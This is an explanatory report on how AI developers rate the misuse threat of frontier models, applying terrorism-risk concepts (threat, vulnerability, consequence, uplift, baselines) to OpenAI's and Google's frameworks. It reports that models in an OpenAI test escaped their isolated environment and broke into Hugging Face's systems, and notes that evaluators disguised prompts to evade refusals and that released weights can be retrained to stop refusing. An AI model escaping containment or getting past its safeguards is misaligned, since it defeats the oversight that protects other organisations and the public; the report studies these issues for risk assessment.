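# How developers rate the misuse threat and risk of frontier AI models

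## What do threat, vulnerability, consequence and risk mean?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities each company tests its models for and the protections it intends to add when a model has them. Much of this concerns misuse, the deliberate use of a model by a person or group to cause harm, as opposed to accidents or an AI system acting on its own. For misuse, the frameworks focus mainly on chemical weapons, biological weapons and attacks on computer systems. Each developer rates its models in these areas, often with a word such as High or Critical on its own scale, and uses the rating to help decide how much protection a model needs.

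It is harder to say what the rating measures. A High rating for biological weapons might mean that more people who want such a weapon could now try to make one, that an attempt would probably work, or that a successful attack would kill a great many people. These claims need different evidence, and a software company is well placed to judge only some of it. People who study terrorism faced the same confusion about twenty years ago, when money depended on the answer, and the terms they settled on also work well for AI misuse.

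In fiscal year 2004, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave $675 million to 50 urban areas it considered at highest risk of terrorist attack. Its formula reportedly gave a city's population a weight of nine, its infrastructure six and information about threats three. Critics complained that the money did not match the risk. RAND, a US policy research institute, pointed out in its 2005 monograph *Estimating Terrorism Risk* that people in this argument often meant different things by "risk". Some called a city high-risk because intelligence suggested that terrorists preferred it as a target. Others considered a nuclear power plant high-risk even if no known group was plotting against it. Others looked at where a city kept its dangerous chemicals, since a storage site near the centre could hurt far more people than the same site out of town. RAND gave each of these ideas its own name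 and measure, then combined them.

### Threat

For RAND, a person or organisation poses a threat when it has both the intent and the capability to do damage. A cult that wants to release nerve agent but can't make any is not a threat in this sense, and neither is a chemist who could make it but has no wish to use it. The *DHS Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010), the field's official dictionary, would call the cult an "adversary", which it defines as someone who has the intent to do harm but may lack the means. The term is useful for thinking about AI because a helpful enough model could turn an adversary into a threat by providing the capability it lacks.

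The pairing of intent with capability is older than the terrorism literature. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the defence analysts' adage "threat = capability × intent" to what appears to be its source, a 1958 paper on threat perception by the political scientist J. David Singer. His version was:

Threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because Singer multiplies capability by intent, the threat is zero if either one is zero. He was writing about Cold War disarmament and concluded that states should hand their weapons to the United Nations, which would have reduced their capability. Greenhough notes that the Cold War instead ended through a loss of intent, when the Soviet Union fell.

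The adage dropped two of Singer's words, "perception" and "estimated". They matter because his formula describes how dangerous a rival looks to another state, which may be wrong about both the rival's capability and its intent. Intent also has no natural unit, so the formula is closer to a way of thinking than to a calculation. It fits states better than it fits small groups. *Intelligence Agencies' Threat Assesment on Terrorism-Based Threats*, which re-examines the attacks of 11 September 2001, treats Singer's model as the foundation of traditional intelligence work but finds it insufficient for terrorist organisations. A few people planning an attack in a rented flat give an analyst much less to count than a country with missiles does.

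To get a usable number, RAND measures threat narrowly, as the probability that someone attacks a specific target, in a specific way, during a specific period. Radiological and nuclear attacks on the same stadium are therefore separate threats. RAND organised threats by type of attack because its readers had to decide which places to protect, whereas intelligence agencies usually organise their work by group of attackers because they want to find and stop those people. DHS also allows "threat" to mean a person, an action or a natural event, but when it calculates the risk of a deliberate attack, it uses the word for the likelihood that an adversary attempts one, given both intent and capability.

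Threat doesn't cover whether an attack would work or how many people it would hurt. Risk combines threat with both of these, so the two terms aren't interchangeable under these definitions. Greenhough calls them "inherently interchangeable" concepts, which is true in everyday speech.

### Vulnerability and consequence

Vulnerability is the chance that an attack succeeds once it has been launched. RAND compares a typical hotel with a fortified military base. If both were equally likely to face a car bomb, the threat would be the same, but the hotel would be more vulnerable because the bomb would be more likely to do serious damage there. RAND simplifies by assuming that an attack either succeeds and does damage or fails and does none, and it leaves the amount of damage out of vulnerability.

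Vulnerability is usually calculated from several probabilities. DHS gives the example of an attacker who must get past guards, who fail to stop him 10% of the time, and then past security equipment, which fails 30% of the time. If the two failures are independent, the attack succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Each additional barrier multiplies this probability by another fraction, so an attack with many difficult steps can be very unlikely to succeed even if no single step is close to impossible.

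Consequence is the size of the harm if the attack happens and succeeds. It can be measured in deaths, injuries or money, and DHS also includes psychological effects and damage to an organisation's ability to do its job. Deciding how to add up deaths and dollars requires a value judgment that engineering can't settle. The estimate also depends on circumstances that no attacker controls, such as the weather. In one of RAND's examples, somebody sprays a chemical weapon over a crowded beach. More people could die on a humid day with the wind blowing along the beach than on a hot, dry day with the wind blowing out to sea, when the droplets evaporate quickly and drift away from the crowd.

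### The formula

RAND then multiplies the three measures. (The vertical bar means "given that", and E stands for the expected, or average, amount.)

Risk = P(attack occurs) × P(damage | attack occurs) × E(amount of damage | attack occurs and does damage)

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

The result is the average damage to expect over the period, in the same unit as the consequence. RAND saw two advantages in this. Very different targets, such as an airport and an electrical substation, can be compared in the same unit. It also shows which factor each kind of countermeasure reduces. Arresting plotters lowers the threat, while locks, guards and detectors lower the vulnerability. Hospitals and emergency plans lower the consequence.

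Official usage is a little looser. The DHS lexicon calls risk a "function of" the three factors but doesn't specify that they are multiplied. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's training material, *Definition of Risk*, also starts by calling risk a function of the three, then offers their product as a widely used approach. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepts the three factors but considers plain multiplication inadequate for terrorism, where the factors affect one another.

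The US Coast Guard built its Maritime Security Risk Analysis Model on the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. The model, which DHS cites as a method for assessing risk at American ports, went into the field in 2006 and scored each type of attack against each target. The Coast Guard's intelligence centre supplied the threat data, so staff at the port did not have to guess what terrorists wanted. The port staff supplied the details of the target, working with its owners and the local police. The vulnerability score combined how achievable the attack was, how good the owner's, police's and Coast Guard's security was, and how well the target could withstand an attack. An AI developer that rates misuse risk by itself has to estimate all three factors or leave some out.

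### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and describe no real weapon or group. Take one type of attack, carried out with the tools that attackers already have:

0.2 attempts a year × 0.05 chance of success × 1,000 deaths = 10 expected deaths a year

The first number is the threat, an average of one attempt every five years. This is a rate, while RAND's measure is a probability. If attempts arrive at random at this rate of 0.2 a year, the probability of at least one in a given year is about 18%. The rate and the probability are close when attempts are rare, but the gap grows as attempts become more common. The second number is the vulnerability, the one-in-twenty chance that an attempt succeeds. The third is the consequence, the average death toll of a successful attack.

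Ten deaths a year is a long-run average. Multiplying the first two numbers gives 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. About 99 years in 100 would have no deaths from this cause, and the other would have a thousand. RAND, citing the risk analyst Yacov Haimes, notes that the expected value often misrepresents the true risk of rare and extreme events. RAND used the expected value anyway, partly for simplicity and partly because estimates of the worst cases depend so heavily on assumptions.

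A second invented attack has 20 attempts a year, a 0.5 chance of success and one death per success. That is also 10 expected deaths a year, so the risk is the same as for the first attack, even though the threat is a hundred times greater. The second attack ranks higher by threat but lower by consequence. A reader can't tell from a single word like "High" whether the rater meant threat, consequence or risk.

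Threat, vulnerability and consequence also differ in how easy they are to estimate. RAND thought threat was probably the largest source of uncertainty, because it depends on the goals and abilities of people who hide both, and some groups may be almost unknown. Engineers can study vulnerability directly, at least in principle. Consequences can be modelled with the help of a long history of military research into the effects of weapons.

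When the threat is unknown, one option is what DHS calls break-even analysis. Analysts calculate how large the threat would have to be for a precaution to pay for itself, then judge whether the real threat is likely to be larger. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million a year and halves the chance of success in the first example, from 0.05 to 0.025. It then saves 25 expected lives per attempt. At $5 million a life, the value DHS uses in one of its own illustrations, that is worth $125 million per attempt, so the precaution breaks even at 0.04 attempts a year. Anyone who expects more than one attempt every 25 years should therefore buy it, and doesn't need to settle whether the true figure is 0.1 or 0.3 attempts a year.

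### Where the model comes in

The formula has no separate term for the AI model, so a model can change the risk only by changing the threat, vulnerability or consequence, which many other things also affect. The AI Safety Institute at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took this view in the second public draft of its voluntary guidelines for AI developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, January 2025). It wrote that misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone" and that they also depend on the motivations, resources and constraints of malicious actors, on how companies build models into applications, and on society's defences.

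NIST describes three ways a model can raise misuse risk. It can increase the number of people able to take part in an attack, which in the terms above raises the threat. It can make existing attackers better at what they already do, which raises their chance of success and perhaps the damage. Or it can make a new method of attack possible, which would need its own estimates of threat, vulnerability and consequence.

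An attack is generally a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Many attacks also need physical infrastructure or a means of distribution. Attackers may already have better tools than an AI model. NIST suggests that existing controls on dangerous materials may matter substantially more to the real-world risk.

Suppose the 0.05 chance of success in the invented example comes from three independent steps: planning the attack (0.5), obtaining the materials (0.5) and producing and releasing the weapon (0.2). A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise the chance for that step to 1 and the overall chance to 0.1. Expected deaths would double, from 10 a year to 20. They would rise further only if the model also helped with the materials or production, or drew in more attackers.

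The draft guidelines apply to marginal risk, meaning the additional or novel risk that a model introduces. In the example, the marginal risk is 10 of the 20 deaths a year, because the rate was already 10 a year before the model existed.

### Inherent and residual risk

Developers can respond by adding safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or restricting who may use it. Inherent risk is the rating before the developer counts those safeguards, and residual risk is the rating after. If safeguards in the example lower the probability of the planning step from 1 to 0.6, the overall chance of success falls to 0.06 and expected deaths fall from 20 to 12 a year, a cut of 40%. Counting only the deaths the model adds, the figure falls from 10 to 2, a cut of 80%. Both calculations are correct, so a claim that safeguards removed most of the risk is unclear unless the developer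 says which risk it started from. The 0.6 would also be uncertain in practice, because NIST says that safeguards are often brittle and that few techniques exist for judging whether they are adequate in real conditions.

The official terms are easy to misread. DHS defines residual risk as what remains after protective measures are in place, but lists "unmitigated risk" as a synonym, which most readers would guess means the opposite. Its lexicon has no entry for inherent risk. The nearest is "absolute risk (unmitigated)", the level of risk with no controls. Developers exclude less when they rate inherent risk. They set aside only their own safeguards and assume that the police, laboratory locks and hospitals are still in place.

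DHS adds a warning that applies to both. The risk calculated without countermeasures is a reasonable estimate of what would happen if they were removed when the hazard is a flood, but a poor one when it is terrorism, because the calculation leaves the attackers' behaviour unchanged. The inherent figure of 20 has this flaw because it is based on 0.2 attempts a year with or without safeguards. More people might try if they learned that the model would plan an attack for anyone who asked. At 0.4 attempts a year, the inherent figure would be 40.

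## What should a misuse threat level measure?

Before giving a model a threat level, a developer has to decide where the model belongs in the formula, and there are three plausible places. The model can count as part of the attacker's means, so greater abilities or easier access raise the threat. Its safeguards can count under vulnerability, as a barrier the attacker must get past, like the guards in the DHS example. Or the level can describe only the model's ability and leave out attackers and defences.

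An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose ten people a year want to carry out a certain attack, and anyone with a workable plan tries it, with a 5% chance of success. One of the ten can write a plan unaided. A new model without safeguards would write one for each of the other nine. With safeguards, it refuses seven of those nine, so three of the ten end up with a plan.

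| Where the model sits | What the level measures | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the attacker's means | People with both the wish and a workable plan | 10 a year | 3 a year |
| Means, with safeguards as a barrier | People who set out to attack | 10 a year | 10 a year, but each one's chance of success falls from 5% to 1.5% |
| Ability alone | Whether the model can write a workable plan | Yes | Yes |

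Successful attacks fall from 0.5 a year to 0.15 on both the means and barrier accounts, so the risk is the same. The threat differs because the two accounts define the start of an "attempt" differently. On the means account, an attempt begins when someone with a plan starts buying materials, so a refusal prevents the attempt and lowers the threat (3 attempts × 0.05 chance of success). On the barrier account, it begins when someone first asks the model for help, so a refusal makes the attempt fail and lowers the vulnerability (10 attempts × 0.015). A company could therefore correctly say that its safeguards cut the threat by 70% or that they left it unchanged, depending on which definition it uses.

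### Testing the three accounts

Counting the model as means fits the usual definition of threat best, because a helpful model can supply the capability that a would-be attacker lacks. For example, according to RAND, specialised biological software generally takes expertise to use, which hinders misuse, but AI agents (language models that can operate other software) may let people with little training use it. On this view, access also matters, because a model that only fifty vetted laboratories can use adds little to anyone else's means.

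The drawback is that the level then depends on whether the safeguards keep working. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can disable filters that run outside the model and retrain the model until it stops refusing. If one of the ten people in the example knows how to do this and shares the result, the threat rises from three back to ten.

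Counting safeguards as a barrier lets a reader see how much of the reassurance comes from them. If someone finds a way round the refusals, the threat stays at ten and only the vulnerability has to change. But a person whom one model refuses can try another, whereas everyone who attacks a building has to deal with its guards. If an equally able model without safeguards is free to download, all ten people get a plan, and the new model's refusals don't lower the risk. Vulnerability also normally describes a target, and a refusal doesn't protect any particular target.

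Ability alone is the easiest thing for a developer to rate, because it can test its own model but has no special knowledge of terrorists. The level also stays the same when a safeguard fails. But a model kept inside a company gets the same level as one that anybody can download. A level that leaves out intent and access isn't a threat level in the sense used so far, and "capability level" would be a better name.

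A developer can probably defend a capability level better than the other two, provided it reports the strength of its safeguards separately. The developer still has to say what kind of attacker the model could help, because a model that would help a trained virologist may be useless to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. It doesn't have to estimate how many such attackers exist.

### From ability to real attacks

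Computer security has the clearest evidence that a model's ability alone can be a misleading measure of threat. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, object that many researchers treat a language model's success at hacking exercises as direct evidence of risk. Risk assessment normally means identifying a hazard, then estimating how often it will happen and how much damage it will do. Choosing a skill to test identifies the hazard, but the score is only part of the evidence about how often it will happen, which also depends on whether attackers adopt the model.

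They give four reasons why attackers might use a tool. It can cut their costs, let them target many more victims at once, require little skill, or help them evade defences. To assess damage, they ask who would use the tool, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it lets people attack who couldn't before.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example of ability without much visible effect is phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people out of passwords or money. Language models write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, saw a slow rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. If losing free addresses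 reduced phishing that much, the difficulty of writing emails was probably never what limited it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may instead have been slow to adopt the new tools.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda then ran their own test. They wrote 100 neutrally worded requests of the kind an attacker might make during a working day, such as fixing a faulty script. They gave these to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were leading models in 2024. The models complied with 90% to 99% of the requests, and their answers were correct 52%, 55% and 33% of the time respectively. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate. The help sped up known techniques but did not enable new ones, and users still needed technical knowledge to benefit.

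That rating is a judgment, not based on any estimate of attacks or losses, and it applies to old models answering questions in a chat window. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal security tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the models as having done much of the attack on their own. An attacker with a model like that might need far less skill and fewer staff, so two of the four adoption factors would look quite different today. The moderate rating is out of date, but the questions used to reach it are still good.

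Lukošiūtė and Swanda also consider the objection that broad testing is useful as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will take up. They reply that researchers have limited time and must prioritise. The objection is stronger for developers than for researchers, because a developer has to choose its safeguards before release, when nobody outside has had a chance to adopt the model.

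### Which attacker, and which task

The same model can help different attackers in different ways. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a state with a small cell of home-grown extremists. The state already has scientists, so the danger is that a model helps it produce a weapon on an industrial scale or create a new disease agent. The cell would ask basic questions, and the danger is that it acquires any weapon at all. The paper argues that tests should focus more on low-skilled attackers, who are more likely to attempt a biological attack than highly capable ones, gain more from a model's help, and can still do substantial harm.

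Developers often leave the attacker vague. Zhang surveyed the published policies of 12 developers as of April 2026. Magic gave one of the fuller descriptions. It specified a cyberattacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to work and $1 million to spend on computing. Others used undefined labels such as "well-resourced", and several described no attacker at all. Detail can also vary within a policy. The Emirati company G42, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its biological threshold by what "an individual with only introductory biology experience" could do, while its cyber threshold describes only the attack.

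Zhang's solution is a profile with six entries: skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each has four or five tiers. The tiers for money range from under $1,000 to over $10 million, with past attacks as reference points. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. The tiers for time range from less than a day to more than six months.

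Two of Zhang's profiles show why one overall grade isn't enough. A radicalised microbiology graduate works alone and has almost no money, but has access to a university laboratory and several months to spare. A criminal gang of five has more money and better AI skills, but it knows little about its target and wants a payoff within a week. Both could be graded "moderately capable". The graduate already knows the science and mainly needs help with planning, so a fair test would give planning tasks to trained biologists. Because the gang needs facts about its target, its test should measure how much the model speeds up the search for them.

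The tiers are difficult to apply, even for their author. Zhang describes the graduate as having little experience of AI beyond consumer products, but assigns the second tier of AI skill, which is for people who run their own models. With 29 tiers, two raters could easily disagree about the same person. Three types of actor would probably be enough for a published level: a novice, a trained group and a state, as long as the developer states what knowledge, equipment, money and time each one has.

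The task needs the same care. Ackerman and colleagues give the example of a model that fails 75% of the questions in a test, while the 25% it gets right add up to fairly complete instructions for one step in making a weapon. The average score looks reassuring and hides the danger. To avoid this, they arranged their test of bacterial weapons in five layers:

- Categories are the broad stages of an attack, such as production.
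- Elements are the parts of a category, such as growing a first small culture.
- Tasks are specific activities within an element.
- Queries are questions an attacker might ask in order to complete a task.
- Prompts are the exact words someone types into the model.

Every prompt belongs to a query, every query to a task, and so on up the hierarchy, so an evaluator can see which stage of an attack a model helps with most. The nine categories start with the decision to use a biological weapon and include choosing a target and avoiding detection, which require little biology. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, similarly recommends tasks that match the individual steps on a path to harm. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, tags each prompt with the presumed skill of the person asking (low, medium or high).

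Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried out the five-layer test in a later paper of the same series. They put 1,010 prompts to an unnamed, openly available model, and 15 experts graded the answers. On the stricter of two thresholds, the model got an F for accuracy because too many of its answers were accurate. It got a C for completeness and an A for how little danger its answers would pose if they became public. The overall grade was B+. A threat level based only on accuracy would have been far worse than one based on the danger its answers posed.

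Their guide recommends rating the model twice, once without safeguards and once as people actually use it. In the second rating, a higher refusal rate lowers the score. This fits the argument above for reporting ability and safeguards separately. But the pilot couldn't compare the two ratings because the team had no version of the model without safeguards. The team also disguised many of the prompts to get past the model's refusals, so its 8.1% refusal rate doesn't show how often it would refuse plain requests.

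CSIS uses a metaphor of ladders and gates to consider the attacker and the task together. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular attacker, and its height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how severe the harm would be. The attacker's ladder already has some rungs, such as money, staff or laboratories, and a model can add more. The key measure is how far the attacker still has to climb. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment adds a rung for everyone. A novice would still need centrifuges, but a state with a civilian nuclear industry may be close to the gate.

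The picture helps identify what an attacker still lacks, but it has no units. It also makes the rungs look interchangeable, although good advice can't make up for missing uranium. Multiplying the steps' chances of success, as in the previous section, handles this better because a single step with zero chance makes the attack impossible.

### Uplift and the baseline

Once the attacker and task are fixed, the threat level should measure how much the model helps, which is called uplift. Ackerman and colleagues define uplift as how far a model outperforms another source of information, such as a search engine, on the same tasks. A model that accurately repeats what is already on the web gives little uplift, although it gives some if it finds the information much faster. Ackerman and colleagues kept only prompts that ordinary searching couldn't easily answer, so a good answer in their test is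 a sign of uplift over the web.

An alarming result can be impossible to interpret without a comparison. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The exercise drew attention from policymakers and journalists, but it did not compare the chatbot with Google or any other tool, so nobody could tell what the chatbot had added.

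The choice of comparison alone can determine a model's threat level. Suppose a developer rates a model High if it raises the share of novices who can write a workable plan by at least 20 percentage points. If 60% of novices succeed with the new model in a test, it is rated High only if 40% or fewer succeed in the comparison group.

| Baseline | Succeed without the new model | Succeed with it | Uplift | Level |
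|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 10% | 60% | 50 points | High |
| Web search and the AI models already available | 50% | 60% | 10 points | Below High |

The novices, task, model and rule are the same in both rows. Web search alone is the right baseline for measuring how AI as a whole has changed the threat. A baseline that includes existing models is better for measuring what this release will change, which is the marginal risk defined earlier.

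A moving baseline can hide a large cumulative increase, though. Suppose five models come out in turn, each raising the success rate by 10 points over the one before. The rate climbs from 10% to 60%, yet no model is rated High, because each developer compares its model only with the previous one. A fixed baseline would show the full 50-point increase, so developers should report results against both.

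The right baseline also depends on the attacker. For cyberattacks, Goldstein and Sastry suggest comparing a model with specialised software, with one person using that software, or with a large team of people and machines. A model that beats one person with good tools may still be no help to a state that employs hundreds of such people. If two developers have different attackers in mind, they are, in Zhang's phrase, "measuring a delta against a different zero", and their levels can't be compared even if both use the word High.

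### Can a rating include intent?

None of this covers whether anybody wants to carry out the attack. Attackers hide their intentions, and analysts tend to assume that attackers would misuse a system the way they themselves would, which Goldstein and Sastry call mirroring. In their example, US government analysts in the 1980s feared that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide their own activities.

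Ackerman and colleagues argue that developers can't treat attackers' intent as constant, because access to a model may make attackers more confident of success and so more willing to try. Their test therefore includes the decision to attempt an attack. Singer's formula multiplies capability by intent as if the two were independent, but if Ackerman and colleagues are right, greater capability also increases intent.

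Even unjustified confidence can have this effect. In the bacterial weapons pilot, the experts rated the likelihood that a user would accept the model's answers at 81 out of 100 on average, but rated the answers' completeness at only 4.75 out of 10. A 4 on their scale means the answer covers some of the steps but is still unlikely to be enough to carry out the task. People might therefore attempt attacks using plans that don't work. Attempts would rise and the success rate would fall, so the number of successful attacks could stay about the same. The acceptance score is only the experts' guess about users, and neither paper measures whether a model changes anyone's intentions.

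The effect is too uncertain to quantify for now. A developer could still state its assumption, for instance that as many people will attempt the attack after release as before.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein, of Georgetown University, and Sastry, of OpenAI, offer a framework called PPOu for sorting the existing evidence. The name stands for plausibility, performance and observed use, three stages of asking whether people are likely to use a system X for a harmful purpose Y. Someone has to think of Y before anyone can test for it.

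The plausibility stage tests whether a model can be used for a particular misuse even once. Experts act as attackers and try to get the model to help, a practice called red-teaming. They may also retrain the model for the task or give it extra tools, since a model that fails even then is less likely to succeed by default. All of this can happen before release. But failure is weak evidence that the model can't do the task, because there may always be a better prompt that the testers missed. Researchers have found, for example, that adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's performance. Goldstein and Sastry suggest adding a safety margin by treating a misuse as plausible if the model comes close enough that later improvements could make it succeed.

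The performance stage, where uplift belongs, covers how well a model performs a malicious task, including how reliably and cheaply, and whether it beats the alternatives. The methods include fixed sets of questions, experiments with people, and estimates of what an attacker would save. In one field experiment, researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. Legislators answered the AI letters only a few percent less often, which suggests that someone could use a model to fake public opinion. Few experiments can get this close to real misuse, because researchers can't ethically give a new model to a propaganda agency or test a weapon. Attackers may also have a version of the model without safeguards, so Goldstein and Sastry recommend testing different versions.

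Observed use is what people do with the system. Investigators look at who uses it, for what purpose and how often. One terrorist who asks a chatbot about chemical weapons once is a different problem from dozens of groups who ask routinely. These findings can also overturn the original threat scenario. Testers might worry about terrorists designing a new chemical, then find that terrorists use the model to choose a time and place for an ordinary attack.

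In the formula's terms, the plausibility and performance stages provide evidence about capability, while only observed use provides direct evidence of intent. That evidence is incomplete. A company can monitor people who use a model on its own servers, but once the weights are public, investigators have to rely on sources such as criminal forums and leaked chats. The cases they find may also differ from the ones they miss.

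A new model has no record of use before its release, so developers must base the intent part of its first rating on what people did with older models. Goldstein and Sastry warn that this can mislead, because attackers who ignored one generation of tools may adopt the next.

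## How do OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta define their levels?

A level is easiest to interpret when its definition includes an attacker, a task and a baseline. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all provide some of these, but rarely all three for the same level. They also revise their definitions often, so a reader needs to know which version of a framework a company used for a given rating. Since September 2023 they have issued 17 versions of their main frameworks, nine of them from Anthropic.

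### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI published its first *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and version 2 on 15 April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Version 2 covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. AI self-improvement means speeding up AI research and isn't a form of misuse. Each area has two levels, High and Critical. High is for abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical is for abilities that could open a new route with no ready precedent. A model below High has no level.

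A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it gives a "novice" meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The baseline is what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

A model reaches Critical in biology if it can do either of two things. The first is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the class that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ranks as most dangerous. The second is to carry out all the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat, whether a regulated agent or a new one, without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. A model could therefore move from High to Critical without knowing any more biology, if it learned to do the novice's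 laboratory work itself.

OpenAI defines its cybersecurity levels without specifying an attacker or a baseline year. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful software flaws. A model reaches Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them, without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

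At the High level, OpenAI must protect the model's weights during development and have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model outside the company. If the model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also protect against the model's own misbehaviour before using it internally on a large scale. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls strict enough for that level, which it had not done when it published version 2.

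OpenAI's table has one column for a model's ability and another for the risk that could follow. For the High level in biology, the risk is that people outside governments carry out more attacks with known agents. Separating the two is sensible, since tests of a model can't show how many people will try to make a weapon.

OpenAI has changed how a model's risk level affects its release between versions of its framework. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Under version 2, it can release a model rated High if the safeguards are sufficient. Fortune reported that OpenAI would also consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

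OpenAI is revising its framework again. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI considered the framework a poor fit for the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cites the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity.

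OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by mid-November. Its *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still applied the existing Critical threshold. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, said the company was working on a framework to codify its new practices, including structured arguments that a training run is safe. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, described further changes to how OpenAI trains and releases models. Until a new version appears, High and Critical keep their April 2025 definitions.

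### OpenAI's Tiers 1 to 3

OpenAI has a second scale in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When it announced the document, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and that the new framework applies the relevant parts of it to OpenAI's legal duties.

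The tiers closely follow the older levels. In biology, Tier 2 is worded almost the same as High, including the novice and the 2021 baseline, and Tier 3 almost the same as Critical. In cyber, Tier 3 also matches Critical, but OpenAI defines Tier 2 as substantial uplift to "small organizations", a type of attacker that High doesn't mention.

Tier 1 is new and loosely defined. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), it covers models that offer minimal advantage over search engines and public information, or that give experts minor help. But OpenAI's examples include step-by-step procedures with specific parameters and unprompted advice on common failures, which could help some people a lot. A model that gives novices substantial help, but not enough to create a known threat, seems to fall between Tiers 1 and 2.

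Some of the examples in the cyber Tier 1 don't help much in deciding whether a model belongs in the tier, because they aren't abilities of the model. Some are things that users ask for, such as publicly documented attack methods, and one is a coordinated campaign against several organisations.

Despite their name, CBRN tiers 2 and 3 also cover only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains that expertise in nuclear weapons is classified and that attackers would still need fissile material and specialised equipment. The Preparedness Framework puts nuclear and radiological threats in a separate research category without High or Critical levels.

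The Preparedness Framework attaches specific safeguards to High and Critical. The governance framework's tier tables list no safeguards, but OpenAI considers the tier when it decides whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. A reader who sees "Tier 2" for biology can look up High in the Preparedness Framework to see what OpenAI plans to do about it. The two levels don't match exactly, because the governance framework has a lower cut-off for severe harm.

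### Google's Tracked and Critical Capability Levels

Google published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and new versions in February and September 2025. Version 3.1, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), came out on 17 April 2026. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are "significant" but not severe.

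Google and OpenAI mean quite different things by "Critical". In biology, Google's Critical is closer to OpenAI's High, because it concerns attackers with limited means and requires safeguards before release but does not require a halt to development.

Google rates a model Critical for CBRN if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The Tracked level uses the same attackers and scenarios, but the possible harm is smaller. For cyberattacks, Google defines only a Critical level, which a model reaches if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google doesn't specify the attacker in this definition. Outsiders can't check a rating against the reference scenarios because Google doesn't publish them.

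A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code and other content).

"Expected harm" in these definitions is a measure of risk, even though Google calls the thresholds capability levels. In the first section's invented example, the model added 10 expected deaths a year, given 0.2 attempts a year. With 0.02 attempts a year, it would add only one. Google therefore has to assume something about attackers and defences to judge whether a model has reached a level.

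A model that reaches either level needs safeguards and a review of the remaining risk before Google releases it outside the company. For a Critical level, Google adds a safety case, a written argument that the severe risk is now acceptable. It also recommends "security level 2+" for the weights, which is the second level of RAND's scale for protecting model weights plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each Critical level so it has time to prepare.

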